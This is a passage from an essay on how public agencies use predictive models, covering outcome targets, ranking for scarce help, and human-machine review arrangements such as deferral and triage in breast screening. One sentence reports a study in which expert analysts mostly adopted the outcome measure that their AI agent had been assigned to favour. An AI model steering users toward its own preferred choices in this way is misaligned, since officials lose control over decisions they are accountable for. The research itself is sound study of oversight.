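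Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this decision dependency. One remedy is to train the model only on the families the agency left alone. This works if every type of family was sometimes left alone and if, among families with the same recorded facts, the agency's choice had nothing to do with how they would have fared without help. The second condition is hard to meet because screeners often act on a caller's tone or something else that isn't recorded, so the families they left alone may have been safer than they looked on paper. The model would then underestimate the risk to the other families.

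Analysts increasingly ask language models to write this kind of code, so Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would spot the problem. Without a hint, none of the six earlier models dealt with it in the child welfare or healthcare tasks. The five newer models dealt with it in 23% of child welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In another 57% of child welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanation but did not correct it in the code. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the success rate rose to 99–100%. For the newer models, a plain description of how past decisions affected outcomes was almost always enough.

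An analyst who knows about this mistake can easily avoid it, but she may not think to question the software. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that researchers had randomly assigned their AI agent to favour. An agency could easily end up with a target that none of its officials chose.

Arrest data create a similar problem in policing. Suppose people carry illegal drugs equally often in two districts, but police search three times as many people in one of them. Arrest records will show roughly three times as much drug crime in that district, and a model trained on them will assign more patrols there. Those patrols will make more arrests, which will seem to confirm the forecast.

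An agency can also misdirect help even when its risk predictions are accurate. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes research which found that child welfare tools predicted maltreatment, partly from how cooperative a family was with caseworkers, when they could have assessed whether services worked. The people at highest risk may not be those who would benefit most from help. If outreach lowers one man's chance of returning to jail from 80% to 76% and another's from 40% to 20%, the second man benefits five times as much, but a ranking by risk puts the first man ahead.

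*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) examines a programme that used a model to choose whom to contact. It raises the possibility that the people at the top of the list need more than outreach can give them, and that people with moderate needs would benefit more. The researchers therefore set out to compare the effect of outreach at high, medium and lower risk. They counted everyone the model selected, including people whom staff never reached, because the programme's costs include them too.

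*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a general weakness, since most such systems are risk models that developers judge by predictive accuracy, and nobody has to show that they improve outcomes. A study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts, for example, suggested weak or no effects on students' success. Predicting benefit is also difficult, because nobody ever sees the same person both with and without help, so an agency needs an experiment or strong assumptions to estimate the difference. Liu and colleagues also describe a large trial in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended the employment programme expected to help each jobseeker most.

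An agency may also have good reasons to put the person in greatest need first, as hospitals and shelters often do, even if someone else would gain more. But the agency should choose that principle openly and then check whether its help benefits the people it puts first, because a risk score does not measure that.

### Ranking people for scarce help

The cut-off rule is not enough when more people qualify than the agency can serve. A shelter with 50 free places and 400 applicants above the cut-off has to rank them or allocate the places another way. Moon and Guha (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that research has concentrated on making the scores fairer and more accurate and has neglected the effects of ranking itself.

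They compare two simple schemes. In hierarchical prioritisation, the agency serves everyone in the top category, then everyone in the next, until the places run out. People in the category where the places run out have equal chances, and those in lower categories get nothing. In weighted prioritisation, each category receives a fixed share of the places. Under the hierarchy, a newcomer to a category reduces the chances of people in lower categories but not of those in higher ones. With fixed shares, growth in one category does not reduce the chances of people in the others.

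Moon and Guha applied both schemes to October 2024 data on the shelter population of a large North American city, ranking families above single adults. They compared refugees with everyone else, although neither scheme considers refugee status. With housing for 468 people, or 5% of the population, the hierarchy gave refugees a 5.5% chance and others a 4.4% chance. An official might see this as a gap of about one percentage point, but someone waiting for a home might notice that refugees' chances were 26% better. A weighted scheme that reserved 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults halved that relative gap to 13%.

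The model has no prediction errors and no discrimination within categories, so the whole gap comes from the ranking and from who belongs to which category. This is the paper's most useful result, because it means a more accurate score would not remove the gap. Moon and Guha also show that relative gaps become unstable when one group's chances are close to zero. If two groups have chances of 40% and 1%, the first is 40 times as likely to get a place. If both chances rise by one percentage point, the first group is only 20.5 times as likely to get a place, although the difference is still 39 percentage points.

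Moon and Guha call the gaps under hierarchy "explosive", which seems too strong for their own example, where the relative gap peaked at about a quarter when housing was scarcest. Very large gaps arise only when a group is almost absent from the top category. The weighted scheme has a drawback that doesn't appear in the comparison of refugees with others. It houses the same number of people, but about 140 of the 468 places go to single adults, whereas the hierarchy would have given all 468 to families. If families really are in greater need, the weighted scheme leaves some people in greater need homeless to make the chances more even. They chose the 70/30 split arbitrarily, studied a single round of allocation and did not model lotteries or queues. They don't reject prioritisation, and their results don't identify the right scheme, but the results do show that the allocation rule is a policy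 choice separate from the target and the cut-off.

### Whether facts and values come apart

Prediction and judgement seem harder to separate than the formula suggests. Before a model can estimate the chance of an error in a claim, someone has to decide whether a discrepancy of two euros is an error, and whether an honest mistake counts the same as a lie. That decision determines how the data are labelled, and so affects every score. Hand-coded categories have the same problem, as in the unemployment rule from Rystrøm and colleagues that may exclude women on maternity leave.

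The Allegheny audit gives examples of such choices in work that looks purely technical. The tool's developers had to set a threshold to select which facts about a family the model would use, and in a footnote they called their choice "rather arbitrary". It could have determined whether a parent's mental health diagnosis or past use of public benefits counted towards the score. The developers also chose to show screeners one result for a whole household, based on its highest-scoring child. In the audit's example, a call concerns a five-year-old with a score of 5, but a 15-year-old sibling scores 18, so the whole family is classed as high-risk. Under this rule, 33% of Black households and 20% of other households fell into the high-risk group.

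Although no stage is free of values, an agency need not give up dividing the decision, because the main purpose of the division is to show who is responsible for each choice. The agency can list the choices that involve judgement, including the label, the categories, the facts the model may use, the way scores are combined, the cut-off and the allocation rule, and name the person responsible for each. The analyst can test how much a choice matters by changing it and counting how many people the agency would then treat differently. If the change affects only a handful of people, she can settle the choice herself and record her reasons. If changing the household rule moves hundreds of families in or out of the high-risk group, the accountable official should decide.

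People outside the technical team should read a list like this, because it will still miss choices that its writers regard as purely technical. Consulting outsiders doesn't guarantee that they will be asked about the right things. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examined Allegheny's official documents and found that one evaluation named staff, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as outside stakeholders. The list does not mention parents. The county says it sought the community's views, including at six meetings about the project. At community meetings, presenters explained that the tool used only data the county already held. Parents could accept that answer and still object to the choice of removal as the outcome to predict.

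### Choosing which restaurants to inspect

An invented city has 2,000 restaurants and enough inspectors for 300 visits a month. The head of food safety, who is the accountable official, considers catching one serious hygiene violation worth four visits to clean kitchens, so the cut-off is a 20% predicted chance of a serious violation. The model scores 450 restaurants above the cut-off, 150 more than the inspectors can visit in a month. The table sets out one reasonable way to divide the work.

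| Part of the decision | What the city does | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Combines past inspections, licences and complaints, and adds what inspectors notice on their rounds | Software, with additions from inspectors |
| Choosing what to predict | Predicts whether a serious violation is present now; rejects the number of complaints, which depends on who complains | Head of food safety, on the analyst's advice |
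| Defining the label | Lists which violations count as serious, and checks whether strict and lenient inspectors record them differently | Head of food safety for the list; analyst for the check |
| Predicting | Gives each restaurant a probability | Model; the analyst checks its calibration |
| Valuing the results | Sets b = 4 and c = 1 for a visit, and much higher values of c for a closure | Head of food safety |
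| Sharing out scarce visits | Gives 240 visits to the highest scores and 60 to restaurants drawn at random from the rest, so that misses come to light | Head of food safety sets the split; software draws the list |
| Choosing in a particular case | Moves a restaurant up or down the list and records the reason, such as a change of owner last week | Senior inspector |
| Acting | Visits the kitchen, and orders a closure only on what the visit finds | Inspector, within the powers the law gives her |

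## Choosing the order in which people and machines decide

The restaurant plan also sets the order in which the model and the inspectors decide. The model ranks all 2,000 kitchens before an inspector sees any of them, so her skill makes no difference to kitchens left off her list. The city could instead have the model and an inspector judge every kitchen separately, then compare their answers. This would lead to different mistakes from the original plan, even with the same people and the same model.

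### A grid of arrangements

The 2021 proposal from organisation design sorts arrangements by whether the person and the model work in sequence or in parallel, and by whether they do different tasks or the same one. When they work in sequence, only the last one's output directly decides the case, whereas in parallel both outputs do.

| | Different tasks | Same task |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | A model picks the restaurants most likely to have a serious violation, and an inspector visits them | A tool recommends cash bail or release on a signature, and a judge then decides the same question |
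| In parallel | A model checks whether a taxi driver's documents are genuine while an examiner tests her driving, and the licence requires both | A model and a caseworker each decide whether a claim is correct without seeing the other's answer, and the office compares them |

The bail tool is from Dane County, and the other examples are invented. When a person and a machine decide in sequence, whoever goes last has the authority, because they can accept or reject the earlier decision. Having both do the same task costs more than dividing it between them, but their errors can partly cancel out.

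Before using any of these arrangements, the agency also has to decide how to handle cases that the first member lets through and cases where the person and the machine disagree.

### When both must agree and when one is enough

In the benefits office, the model screens claims and caseworkers examine the ones it flags. A bad claim is caught only if the model flags it and the caseworker then finds the error, so in effect both have to agree. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organisations of this kind, called hierarchies, with polyarchies, in which one member's approval is enough.

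Suppose two judges each catch 80% of bad cases and wrongly flag 20% of good ones, and their errors are independent. If both must agree, they catch 64% of bad cases (0.8 × 0.8) and wrongly flag 4% of good ones (0.2 × 0.2). If one is enough, a bad case escapes only when both miss it, so they catch 96%. But a good case now passes only when both clear it, so they wrongly flag 36%. For 1,000 claims, of which 100 are bad, the results are:

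| Rule | Bad claims caught | Good claims wrongly flagged | Claims the second judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 80 | 180 | 0 |
| Both must agree | 64 | 36 | 260 |
| Either is enough | 96 | 324 | 740 |

The second judge reads only the claims that the first judge's answer does not settle. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the cost of further evaluation against the errors it prevents.

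Flagging a claim when either judge objects, rather than only when both do, catches 32 more bad claims but wrongly flags 288 more good ones. Leaving aside staff time, the change is worthwhile only if catching one bad claim matters more than avoiding nine false alarms. The head of the benefits office said it matters as much as avoiding four, so she should require both judges to agree. If half the claims were bad, the change would catch 160 more bad claims and wrongly flag 160 more good ones, so she should let either judge flag a claim. The better rule therefore depends on how common bad claims are as well as on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

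The office must also specify which outcome requires agreement. If it refuses a claim only when the model and the caseworker both recommend refusal, a favorable recommendation from either one is enough for approval.

When a model filters claims first, even the best-trained caseworkers can catch only the bad claims it passes on to them. If the model catches 80% of bad claims, a perfect caseworker still catches only 80%. This limit matters less when the filter selects people for an extra service on top of one that everybody already gets. At Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, the trial in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* used AI to choose which women would get an MRI scan in addition to their mammogram. Even when the AI did not select a woman, two radiologists had examined her mammogram.

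Breast screening has the best evidence on the order of decisions, and benefits offices and inspectorates seem to have nothing comparable. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering about 1.03 million examinations. One was a simulation on 17,884 German mammograms in which either the software or a single radiologist could recall a woman for further tests. The recall rate would have risen from 13.4% to as much as 25.5%, without detecting more cancers than two radiologists did. In a Turkish simulation of the same rule, recalls did not rise, but the researchers had tuned the threshold on the same data they used to test it.

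### Letting the model settle the clear cases

A filter sends people the cases most likely to be bad, whereas deferral sends them the cases that they are more likely than the model to get right. The two differ most on the cases with the highest scores. A filter sends a claim that scores 0.97 to a caseworker, but a deferral system might refuse the claim without human review because its score is so close to 1. Where the law requires a person to decide refusals, the office can limit the model to approvals.

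Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat the choice of cases as a problem of sharing out effort. The agency picks a set of cases for the model and divides its staff's time among the rest, so as to minimise

model's expected errors on its cases + people's expected errors on theirs

People make fewer errors when they have more time, so each case the model decides can improve decisions on the others. If caseworkers have 500 hours for 1,000 claims, each claim gets half an hour. If the model settles 600 of them, each of the other 400 can have 75 minutes. A simple way to choose the 600 is to subtract the model's expected error from the caseworkers' expected error on each claim and give the model the claims with the largest difference.

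Raghu and colleagues tested ways of dividing cases between doctors and an algorithm, using photographs of the retina that doctors examine for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Several doctors had graded each image separately, and a diagnosis agreed after discussion served as the correct answer. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of images and the algorithm on about 4%. The best division of images between them reduced errors to about 3.5%. On about 5% of the images, the doctors were less likely to be wrong than the algorithm. Some of the gain came from reallocating the doctors' effort, so that several of them judged each remaining image. An agency that uses the saved time to cut staff would lose that part of the gain.

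In the same study, the algorithm made no errors on a large group of images. Selecting images by the algorithm's own uncertainty produced a group containing 35% of them, and using separate models to predict the algorithm's and the doctors' errors raised this to 44%. An agency that considers a machine's error much worse than a person's might still automate such a group. But an algorithm that makes no errors in 1,000 test cases could still have a true error rate of about 0.3%, or 300 errors in 100,000 claims.

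Computer scientists have developed a method called learning to defer, which trains the model and the rule for handing cases over together. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace it to papers from 2018 and 2020. The ideal rule is

defer if P(person is right on this case) ≥ P(model is right on this case)

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about a self-employed claimant. A caseworker should decide the claim if caseworkers get 75% of such claims right, but the model should decide it if they get only 55% right. An office that sends every uncertain case to its staff may give them cases that the model would decide more accurately. Comparing accuracy alone also treats all errors as equally bad, so the office would have to add its own weights for misses and false alarms.

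The rule needs a record of how well staff do on each kind of case, and it usually assumes that their accuracy stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system accounts for whether the person's recent decisions were right. It outperformed the standard method on three tasks, but the tests used simulated experts. A real office would learn whether its caseworkers were right only on the cases it had sent them, and perhaps months later.

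Workload also complicates the choice. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models people whose accuracy changes with the number of cases they have already handled. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for handing a case over depends on how busy the experts are. A claim that should go to a caseworker in the morning might therefore be better left with the model at the end of a long day. That would be hard to explain to a claimant who expects the same treatment as everyone else.

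### Advice or an independent answer

When the machine advises, it answers first and the official then decides the same question. This arrangement is easy to introduce because it doesn't change the official's powers or caseload. But nobody can calculate the team's accuracy from the separate accuracies of the official and the machine, because the advice may make the official's answers better or worse. In Dane County, the advice brought no improvement.

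Advice can still save time. In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Sossavi and colleagues report that in this nationwide study the median reading time was 39 seconds with AI and 67 without. Detection was 17.6% higher with AI, and recalls did not change. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of these results.

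The alternative is for the person and the machine to decide independently. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a simple version in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. If the person and the machine agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Every final answer is therefore chosen by at least one person, and the first person cannot simply copy the machine.

Let h be the accuracy of each person and m the accuracy of the machine. If all errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

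hm + [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m]h

The term hm is the probability that the first person and the machine are both right. The square brackets give the probability that they disagree, in which case the second person picks the right answer with probability h. If h is 0.8, the tree is right in 89.6% of cases when m is 0.8, 91.2% when m is 0.85, and 94.4% when m is 0.95. At this value of h, each extra percentage point in the machine's accuracy adds only about a third of a point to the tree's, so the machine alone does better than the tree once its accuracy exceeds about 94%.

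A majority vote among three people who are each right 80% of the time also reaches 89.6%. If the third person votes only when the first two disagree, each case takes an average of 2.32 human decisions, compared with 1.32 for the tree with an equally accurate machine.

In the invented benefits office, where caseworkers are right on 70% of claims and the model on 80%, the tree would get 82.6% right, more than either alone. A second caseworker would have to settle the 38% of claims on which the first caseworker and the model disagree. She would be right on 70% of these, above the 63% needed for the team to match the model. This result depends heavily on the assumption that she doesn't tend to misjudge the same claims as the first caseworker.

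Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing sets of judgements: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether defendants would be rearrested. The tree was between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority vote and used 28–44% fewer human decisions. It was also more accurate than majority votes of 15 people. But it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six sets, so accuracy would not have been enough to justify using it.

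In the rearrest data, which are the closest to public administration, the gain over the majority vote was the smallest, at 2.3 points, and the reduction in human decisions was the largest. The model was a simple formula based on age and the number of earlier offences. The people were 400 online workers, so the result doesn't show how the tree would work with judges or probation officers. In all six collections, Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given, and nobody had to settle a live dispute.

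The agency can also adjust the machine's threshold to choose which kind of error the tree makes more often. If the threshold is so low that the machine classifies every claim as bad, one caseworker's suspicion is enough to reject a claim. A claim is rejected only when both caseworkers find it bad if the threshold is so high that the machine classifies every claim as good. These two extremes are Sah and Stiglitz's two rules, and the agency can set the threshold anywhere between them.

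### When errors overlap

To measure how far two people's answers overlap, Berger and colleagues use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two caseworkers who are each right on 70% of claims will agree on 58% by chance: both will be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. If they actually agree on 79%, kappa is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.5. In the simulation, this means the second caseworker copies the first caseworker's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise.

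Overlap of this size would undo the tree's gain in the benefits office. When the first caseworker is wrong and the model is right, the second caseworker corrects the mistake only 35% of the time, down from 70%. She supports a correct first caseworker more often, but the tree's overall accuracy falls from 82.6% to 76.3%, below the model's 80%. The model alone is more accurate than the tree once kappa exceeds about 0.21, even if the model's errors remain independent of the caseworkers' errors.

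In five of the six collections, people's answers overlapped more with other people's than with the machine's, while in the rearrest data they overlapped slightly more with the machine's. The greater overlap among people helps explain why replacing one person in a majority vote with a machine improved the vote. When people's answers overlap strongly with each other's and with the machine's, the tree cannot beat both the machine and the majority vote at any combination of accuracies.

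An agency can create this overlap without meaning to. At Karolinska, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision. In a benefits office, two caseworkers may have learned the job from the same supervisor, and the model may have learned from both of them. Hiding the first decision removes one cause, and choosing the second caseworker from another team may reduce another. The office should measure the remaining overlap on old claims before it relies on the formula.

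Screening programmes have tried something close to the tree by replacing one of two radiologists with AI and sending disagreements to arbitration, a further review. In the studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, detection stayed about the same, but the effect on arbitration varied widely. In an Australian simulation with 108,970 examinations, initial readings halved while arbitrations rose from about 5 to about 20 per 100 examinations. Sossavi and colleagues warn that such a system may merely move the work. In the simulation, the extra arbitrations would cancel out the time saved on readings if each took as much staff time as nearly seven ordinary readings. This is possible if two senior radiologists meet to discuss an image that one could have read in a minute.

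Using AI does not always increase arbitration. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, one radiologist and AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists, and arbitrations fell by 21%. The study also tested adding AI to both radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the radiologists did not see the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the examination to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had noticed anything. This version found even more cancers, but it did not reduce the number of readings and sent 38% more examinations to a meeting.

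### A randomised test in Swedish breast screening

The strongest evidence for triage in a public service comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden. *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* explains that the Swedish health system is mainly tax-financed, has mostly public providers, and invites all women aged 40 to 74 to screening. Two radiologists normally read each examination. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI.

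The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas in examinations with higher scores. At least one radiologist therefore read every examination, and the AI's score determined only whether a second one did.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report 44.2% fewer readings in the group with AI than in the group without it (61,248 compared with 109,692). Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and the rate of false positives was almost the same.

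The higher number of cancers found at screening did not show whether single reading had missed others. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts, in the final results, the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of less than 20%, and AI narrowly met that limit because the top of the interval was an 18% increase.

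ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction in these later cancers. This is too strong, because the interval includes both a substantial fall and a moderate rise. The trial shows that fewer readings probably didn't cause many more missed cancers, which is what an agency considering triage most needs to know.

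Screening caught 80.5% of all known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. But the AI group had 420 known cancers and the other had 355, although random assignment should have made the groups alike. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found only in a later round, or might never have caused harm, so the higher percentage may overstate the benefit to the women.

MASAI tested triage and advice together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. It covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Gommers said the study did not support replacing health professionals with AI.

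A benefits office would find the design harder to copy than the results suggest. Sweden could save readings because it had been doing two for every examination. An office where one caseworker already handles each claim would save much less, unless it let some claims through without human review, which never happened in MASAI. The office would also need random checks like those in the restaurant plan, because a missed benefit error may never be discovered, whereas a missed cancer usually is.

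### What speaks for each arrangement and how it fails

An office can combine arrangements. It might pay low-scoring claims automatically, have a caseworker examine the rest, and bring in a second caseworker when the first wants to refuse a claim that the model classifies as correct. The extra work would then go into the decisions that can harm claimants most.

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | How it fails |
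|---|---|---|
| Model filters, people examine | Staff concentrate on likely problems and can correct false alarms | Nobody sees the filter's misses, however good the staff are |
| Either the model or a person can flag | Catches the most bad cases | False alarms multiply, especially where bad cases are rare |
| Model settles clear cases and defers the rest | Frees time for hard cases and had the fewest errors in the test by Raghu and colleagues | Depends on estimates of both sides' errors in each case; tired staff or long queues make them wrong; the law may forbid automatic refusals |
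| Model decides how many people read a case | A person sees every case; MASAI cut readings by 44% without a clear rise in missed cancers | Saves little where one person already handles each case; low-scoring cases get less scrutiny |
| Model advises, official decides | Easy to introduce; the official can add facts that the model lacks | She may follow bad advice or dismiss good advice, and still has to handle every case |
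| Person and model decide separately, second person breaks ties | The first person can't copy the model; needs fewer people than a majority vote | Overlapping errors remove the gain; disputes can overload senior staff; a much better model does best alone |

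## Setting the threshold and staffing the reviews

When a model flags cases for people to review, the threshold determines how many files they have to read. An agency that sets the threshold before checking how many reviewers it has may find that nobody has time to read the files properly.

### An office with 8,000 reviews a year

A hypothetical benefits office, larger than the one in the earlier examples, receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 5,000 contain a serious error. Ten caseworkers have a total of 16,000 hours for reviews. A proper review takes two hours, so they can do 8,000.

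If the caseworkers picked 8,000 claims at random, they would find only about 400 errors, at 40 hours of review per error. If a model instead flagged 60% of the claims with an error and 5% of the sound ones, it would produce 3,000 correct flags and 4,750 false alarms. The caseworkers could review all 7,750 flagged claims and have 250 reviews left for random checks on claims the model did not flag. About 39% of the flags would be correct, and the flagged claims would take about five hours of review per error found.

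It may seem odd that a model which wrongly flags only 5% of sound claims is wrong about most of the claims it flags. The explanation is the base rate, the share of all claims that contain an error. Sound claims outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1, so 5% of the sound claims is more than 60% of the faulty ones. In general,

share of flags that are right = r × h / (r × h + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the base rate, h is the share of faulty claims that the model flags, and f is the share of sound claims that it flags. With the same h and f, 75% of flags would be right in an office where a fifth of claims were faulty, and 11% in an office where one in a hundred was. A supplier's test results from another agency therefore don't tell the office how many of its own flags to believe. It needs its own base rate, and the only dependable way to get one is to check some claims at random.

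The outcome for the 4,750 people behind the false alarms depends on the caseworkers. If they wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms, about 238 claimants lose money they were entitled to. If they confirm 30%, 1,425 do. Assuming that caseworkers recognise every real error, 7% of the decisions against claimants are wrong in the first case and 32% in the second, even though the model is the same. If caseworkers kept confirming 30% of false alarms, the analyst would have to cut the share of sound claims the model flags from 5% to about 0.8% to protect as many people as lowering the confirmation rate to 5% would.

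The office's own statistics could easily hide the problem, because managers usually count a flag as right if the caseworker confirmed it. The true share of right flags is 39% whether caseworkers are careful or careless, but this measure puts it at 42% when they are careful and 57% when they are careless, so the careless office appears to have the better model.

### What a lower threshold does

The model still misses 2,000 errors, and a manager may want to lower the threshold to catch more of them. Suppose a lower threshold catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 15% of sound claims, while a higher one catches 45% and wrongly flags 2%.

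| | Higher threshold | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims flagged | 2,250 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Sound claims flagged | 1,900 | 4,750 | 14,250 |
| All flags | 4,150 | 7,750 | 18,250 |
| Share of flags that are right | 54% | 39% | 22% |
| Time available for each flag | 3 h 51 min | 2 h 4 min | 53 min |
| Hours needed at two hours each | 8,300 | 15,500 | 36,500 |

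Moving from the original threshold to the lower one adds 10,500 flags, of which only 1,000 are correct. Most of the extra flags fall below the 20% cut-off that applies when catching an error is worth four needless checks, so they would not be worth checking even if caseworkers had unlimited time.

The caseworkers also have less than half as long for each file at the lower threshold. Suppose they recognise 90% of real errors when they have two hours and 65% when they have 53 minutes. They would then find 2,700 errors at the original threshold and 2,600 at the lower one, despite reviewing more than twice as many flags. Haste may also make caseworkers readier to accept a flag. If they wrongly confirmed 30% of the false alarms at the lower threshold, 4,275 people would have sound claims treated as erroneous.

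### Why attention fades when errors are rare

Caseworkers can stop checking when errors are rare, even if they have enough time. At the original threshold, they find something wrong in about four files out of ten, which gives them a reason to keep looking. If the office also asks them to review the 92,250 claims that the model passed, only 2,000 of those, or one in 46, will contain an error. A caseworker who signs them all off unread will be right 98% of the time. One who checks each claim carefully will be right slightly more often, but she will rarely find an error and will fall behind on her quota.

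Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school treat this as a contract problem. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, they find that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

For example, suppose a caseworker values the effort of checking one of the machine's outputs at £1, and she always notices an error if she checks. If one output in ten is wrong, she does £10 worth of checking on average for each error she finds, so the reward must be at least £10 per error to make checking worthwhile. If one in a hundred is wrong, the reward must be at least £100.

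The office's total bill hasn't grown yet, because it pays the larger reward a tenth as often. But a caseworker who earns £100 for each error she reports has a strong reason to report errors that aren't there, at the claimant's expense. Rewarding her for each decision that turns out to be correct would be safer. However, 99 decisions in 100 would be correct if she read nothing, so checking raises her chance of the reward by only one percentage point. The reward still has to be £100 to cover £1 of effort, and the office now pays it on almost every case. For 10,000 outputs, that comes to £1 million, compared with £100,000 when one output in ten was wrong.

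Few caseworkers receive bonuses of this kind. Their reward is more likely to be getting noticed by a supervisor, avoiding blame or having a clear conscience, and some will check carefully whatever the incentives. Knowledge at Wharton warns managers that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the machine rarely fails. It also says that an organisation may rationally prefer a less reliable system because people stay more engaged with it, which fits Dell'Acqua's findings on recruiters.

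Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a worker who can do a task herself or hand it to an AI, and who then chooses how hard to check the result. For her,

net gain from checking = AI's error rate × chance of spotting an error × value to her of correcting it − effort of checking

As the AI's error rate falls, the gain from checking its work shrinks, until even the first minute of checking is not worth the effort. This happens in the model even though nobody in it is biased towards machines or mistaken about how good they are.

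The paper's illustrative values show how the worker's interests can differ from her employer's. She gains 8 if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. She succeeds 75% of the time on her own, compared with 65% for the AI. Handing the task over therefore reduces her expected result by 1.4, which is 10% of the 14-point difference between success and failure. If it also saves her effort that she values at 2.5, and she is very bad at spotting the AI's errors, she hands the task over and checks nothing. Her employer has 26 at stake in each task and gives her effort only 30% of the weight she does. It would be better off if she did the task herself, because handing it over loses the employer 2.6 and saves it only 0.75.

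A worker who is moderately good at spotting errors also hands the task to the AI, but she checks its work. With a checking skill of 1 on the paper's scale, she and the AI together succeed about 80% of the time, which is better than either alone. But even she stops checking once the AI's error rate falls below about 6%.

The change can be sudden because the worker in this model either does every task of a given kind herself or hands all of them to the AI. In the example, the poor checker does everything herself while the AI's accuracy is below 57%. Once it rises just above that, she hands over everything, and her success rate drops from 75% to 57%. An agency that expects diligence to decline gradually could miss such a drop. The model is theoretical, and it fits a machine that drafts or recommends decisions better than one that only flags files for investigation. Still, it gives managers a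 reason to find out how well each reviewer spots the machine's errors, a skill that may be only weakly related to how well she handled cases before.

### Remedies and what they cost

The cheapest remedy is to flag fewer claims. At the higher threshold in the table, the office misses another 750 errors but spares 2,850 people a needless check. If one error is worth four needless checks, the office is almost as well off as before (7,100 on that scale, compared with 7,250), and it frees 7,200 hours. It could use those hours to have a second caseworker read the file before any decision against a claimant. If it cut staff instead, it would miss the extra errors without making better decisions.

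An office that insists on the lower threshold could hire more caseworkers. It would need 23, up from 10, to spend two hours on each of the 18,250 claims. Each additional error would take about 21 hours to find, four times the average at the original threshold. The extra staff would restore the time available for each file, but 78% of the files would still contain no errors, and 14,250 people with sound claims would still have to find their documents.

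Checking a sample takes less work where the machine or the first reviewer is usually right. Suppose a senior caseworker re-examines one in ten of the decisions against claimants. If the reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms, she reads 324 files and finds about 24 bad decisions. If they confirm 30%, she reads about 440 and finds about 140. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the sample works well as a warning that reviewers are confirming too many false alarms. It doesn't do much for the claimants, because about nine in ten of those wrongly decided against won't be in it. The office has to be willing to reopen the other cases when the sample shows too many bad decisions. Where the law requires a person to consider every refusal, checking a sample can't replace doing so.

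An agency can also add test files with a known error to the real ones. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, adding 1,000 faulty test files raises the share that are wrong to one in ten. In the contracting example, this cuts the reward needed for each correct decision from £100 to £10, and the total bill from £1 million to £110,000. The agency also knows the right answer to every test file, so it can see who is checking. But it has to pay people to read 10% more files, and it has to make the test files convincing, because reviewers will learn to recognise clumsy fakes. It should tell staff that the tests exist, and it must make sure that no test file leads to a payment or a letter.

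Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses real cases for a similar purpose. Since May 2022, a model has screened requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how DWP sends caseworkers a mix of high-risk and control-group requests with the scores removed. The caseworkers don't know which referrals came from the model, so they can't confirm one merely because it did.

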